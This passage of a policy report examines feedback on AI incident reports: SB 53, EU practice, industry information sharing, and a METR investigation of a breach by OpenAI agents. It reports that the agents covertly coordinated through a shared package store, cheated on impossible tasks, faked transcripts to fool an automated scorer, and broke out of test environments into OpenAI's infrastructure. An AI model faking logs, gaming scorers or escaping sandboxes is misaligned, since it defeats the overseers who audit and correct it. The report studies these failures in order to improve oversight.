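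### When the receiving office has no time to answer

An office short of staff can easily drop feedback, because reports keep arriving for a while without it. In the Texas Medical Association's *Reporting Redesign* (2023), Emily Briggs, a family doctor in a small Texas community, said that her local health department used to call every week about reportable diseases and was in daily contact at the height of the pandemic. Afterwards the calls stopped. She said the department had few staff, which left much of the reporting to her own office.

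In some places, health workers receive almost no written feedback. *Assessment of the core and support functions of the integrated disease surveillance* found that 8 of 40 primary health facilities in Zanzibar had received a written report or bulletin in the past year, always about malaria, and that no hospital had received one. *The integrated disease surveillance and response system in northern Ghana* reports that 17 of 18 health workers said they received no real feedback. They heard about surveillance at meetings, or by telephone when their reports contained inconsistencies. If the only calls are about mistakes, people may learn that reporting brings trouble. None of these accounts measured how many reports were lost as a result.

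### What AI companies get back

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report to the legislature every year, starting on 1 January 2027, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed (*Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The law calls for anonymised and aggregated information and does not require the office to reply to the developer that reported an incident. If the office has reviewed only two or three incidents, a summary without names will either be too vague to help an engineer or make the companies easy to guess. The Hugging Face breach may not appear in the report, because officials said it fell below the reporting threshold.

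In the EU, developers mostly get questions back. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices after their incidents, and about signs that new models are harder to monitor. The answers could be very useful to other developers, but GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require companies to share lessons across the industry. In November the AI Office gave its Advisory Forum, which includes company and civil society representatives, an overview that covered incidents. Publishing a version of it would be a start on a bulletin.

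AI companies also share information privately. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025. Under it, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which they may use only for safety and security. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge it. Non-member companies, including the Chinese developers of open-weight models, get nothing from it yet, though the Forum hopes to admit more developers.

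The AI Incident Database is open to everyone, and anyone can subscribe to notices of new incidents. Its weakness is in the records it receives. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the database's founders expected companies and governments to contribute their own records, but after eight years this hasn't happened as the founders had hoped. He blames product liability, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use a candid written account of a failure against the company. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. This may make one company's products safer, but other developers would learn nothing from it.

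The clearest case of an AI developer learning from another's incident came from a public statement. Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own break-ins two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, evidently in response. Both companies had belonged to the Forum's exchange for 16 months by then, but outsiders don't know whether it had carried an earlier warning.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

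Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 examining the breach. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It contains several findings that another developer could check against its own systems:

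- The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they all installed software through the same package store, which did not keep users apart. About 1,200 of them used it as a message board, and some 700 joined the attack.
- Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the required way, and agents with such targets looked for ways to cheat.
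- The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they learned to fake them. At least 96 transcripts show one command while the agent ran another.
- The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion, was too narrow. The investigators understood the incident much better after OpenAI added nearly everyone who had used the message board.

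The faked commands matter to any regulator that plans to audit logs, because an agent may have altered the evidence. The faked commands that METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler fakes. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though other copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how to correct it, whether the safeguards worked, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The study period ended on 13 July, so it excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also excluded similar message boards that had appeared during training since May. Another developer would learn from the report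 how to test its sandboxes, but not how to train a model that wouldn't try to escape them.

OpenAI's own account supplies some of the missing information. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. The lessons section of OpenAI's technical report calls for security controls that work independently of one another. But the METR team did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

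The investigators also needed OpenAI's permission to investigate. They stand by their conclusions, but write that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting decisions. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, argued that investigators should have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, and that the law should require this if companies won't offer it. That seems right for the most serious incidents, because a company that can set the questions can leave out the most embarrassing one. A voluntary inquiry is still much better than none, and this one was published only six weeks after the breach.

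### What to publish and what to hold back

Companies have good reasons to limit what others learn from their incidents. Details can reveal how they build their models, and a description of an attack can help somebody repeat it.

OpenAI let the investigators quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. But METR states that, except where marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The restrictions were much worse for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster.

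The difference probably comes from the subject, because a competitor gains little from learning that a package store let agents talk to each other, but a lot from learning how a company speeds up its research. Most lessons about faulty test environments should therefore be publishable. Lessons about training are harder to publish, because the detail that would help another developer avoid the behaviour may also be a trade secret. Those lessons could go to the regulator and to safety staff at other companies, under an agreement like the Forum's that restricts their use.

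The risk that published findings will be misused depends mostly on when they are published. Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw first and publish after the maker has had time to fix it, often 90 days. A regulator could warn the companies at risk immediately, publish the general pattern within weeks, and withhold working attack methods until the flaw is fixed. Some methods may be too dangerous to publish even then, especially if future models could learn them from the text. The regulator should always state what kind of information it has withheld, as METR did in a table, so that readers know how far to trust the rest.

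### A schedule for one report

Suppose a regulator receives Tellan's report of 11 November about the misdirected refunds. The table assigns each reply to an owner with an invented name, because replies tend not to get sent when everyone is responsible for them.

| When | What Tellan receives | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| One day: 12 November 2026 | A reference number, a telephone number, and a request to switch off the refund tool at the other 14 shops and keep the logs | Aoife Brennan, duty officer |
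| One month: 11 December 2026 | The grade the office has given the incident, whether other suppliers have reported the same fault, and the wording of an anonymous warning in the next bulletin | Daniel Keane, case officer |
| One year: 11 November 2027 | Whether the fix has held, how many similar reports have arrived, and what other companies changed after the warning | Ruth Daly, head of follow-up and editor of the bulletin |

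If the office decides to do nothing, Keane should tell Tellan and explain why. Somebody also has to check whether the company did what it promised in order to write the one-year reply. GovAI recommends this check, which regulators could easily forget.

Twenty companies with 30 reportable incidents each would send 600 reports a year. The times below are assumptions.

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
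| First reading, 4 hours each | 2,400 |
| Reply within a day, 15 minutes each | 150 |
| Answer after a month, 3 hours each | 1,800 |
| Check after a year, 1 hour each | 600 |
| Monthly bulletin, 40 hours an issue | 480 |
| **Total** | **5,430** |

At 1,600 working hours per person a year, this work would take about three and a half people, nearly two of them for feedback. An office that budgets only for reading reports will have one or two staff and no time to reply. Replying within a day at weekends would also require an on-call rota, unless the regulator limited weekend replies to failures that were still happening.

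These hours don't include investigations. The METR team used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days. A regulator that didn't want to depend on the company under investigation would have to pay for the computing itself.
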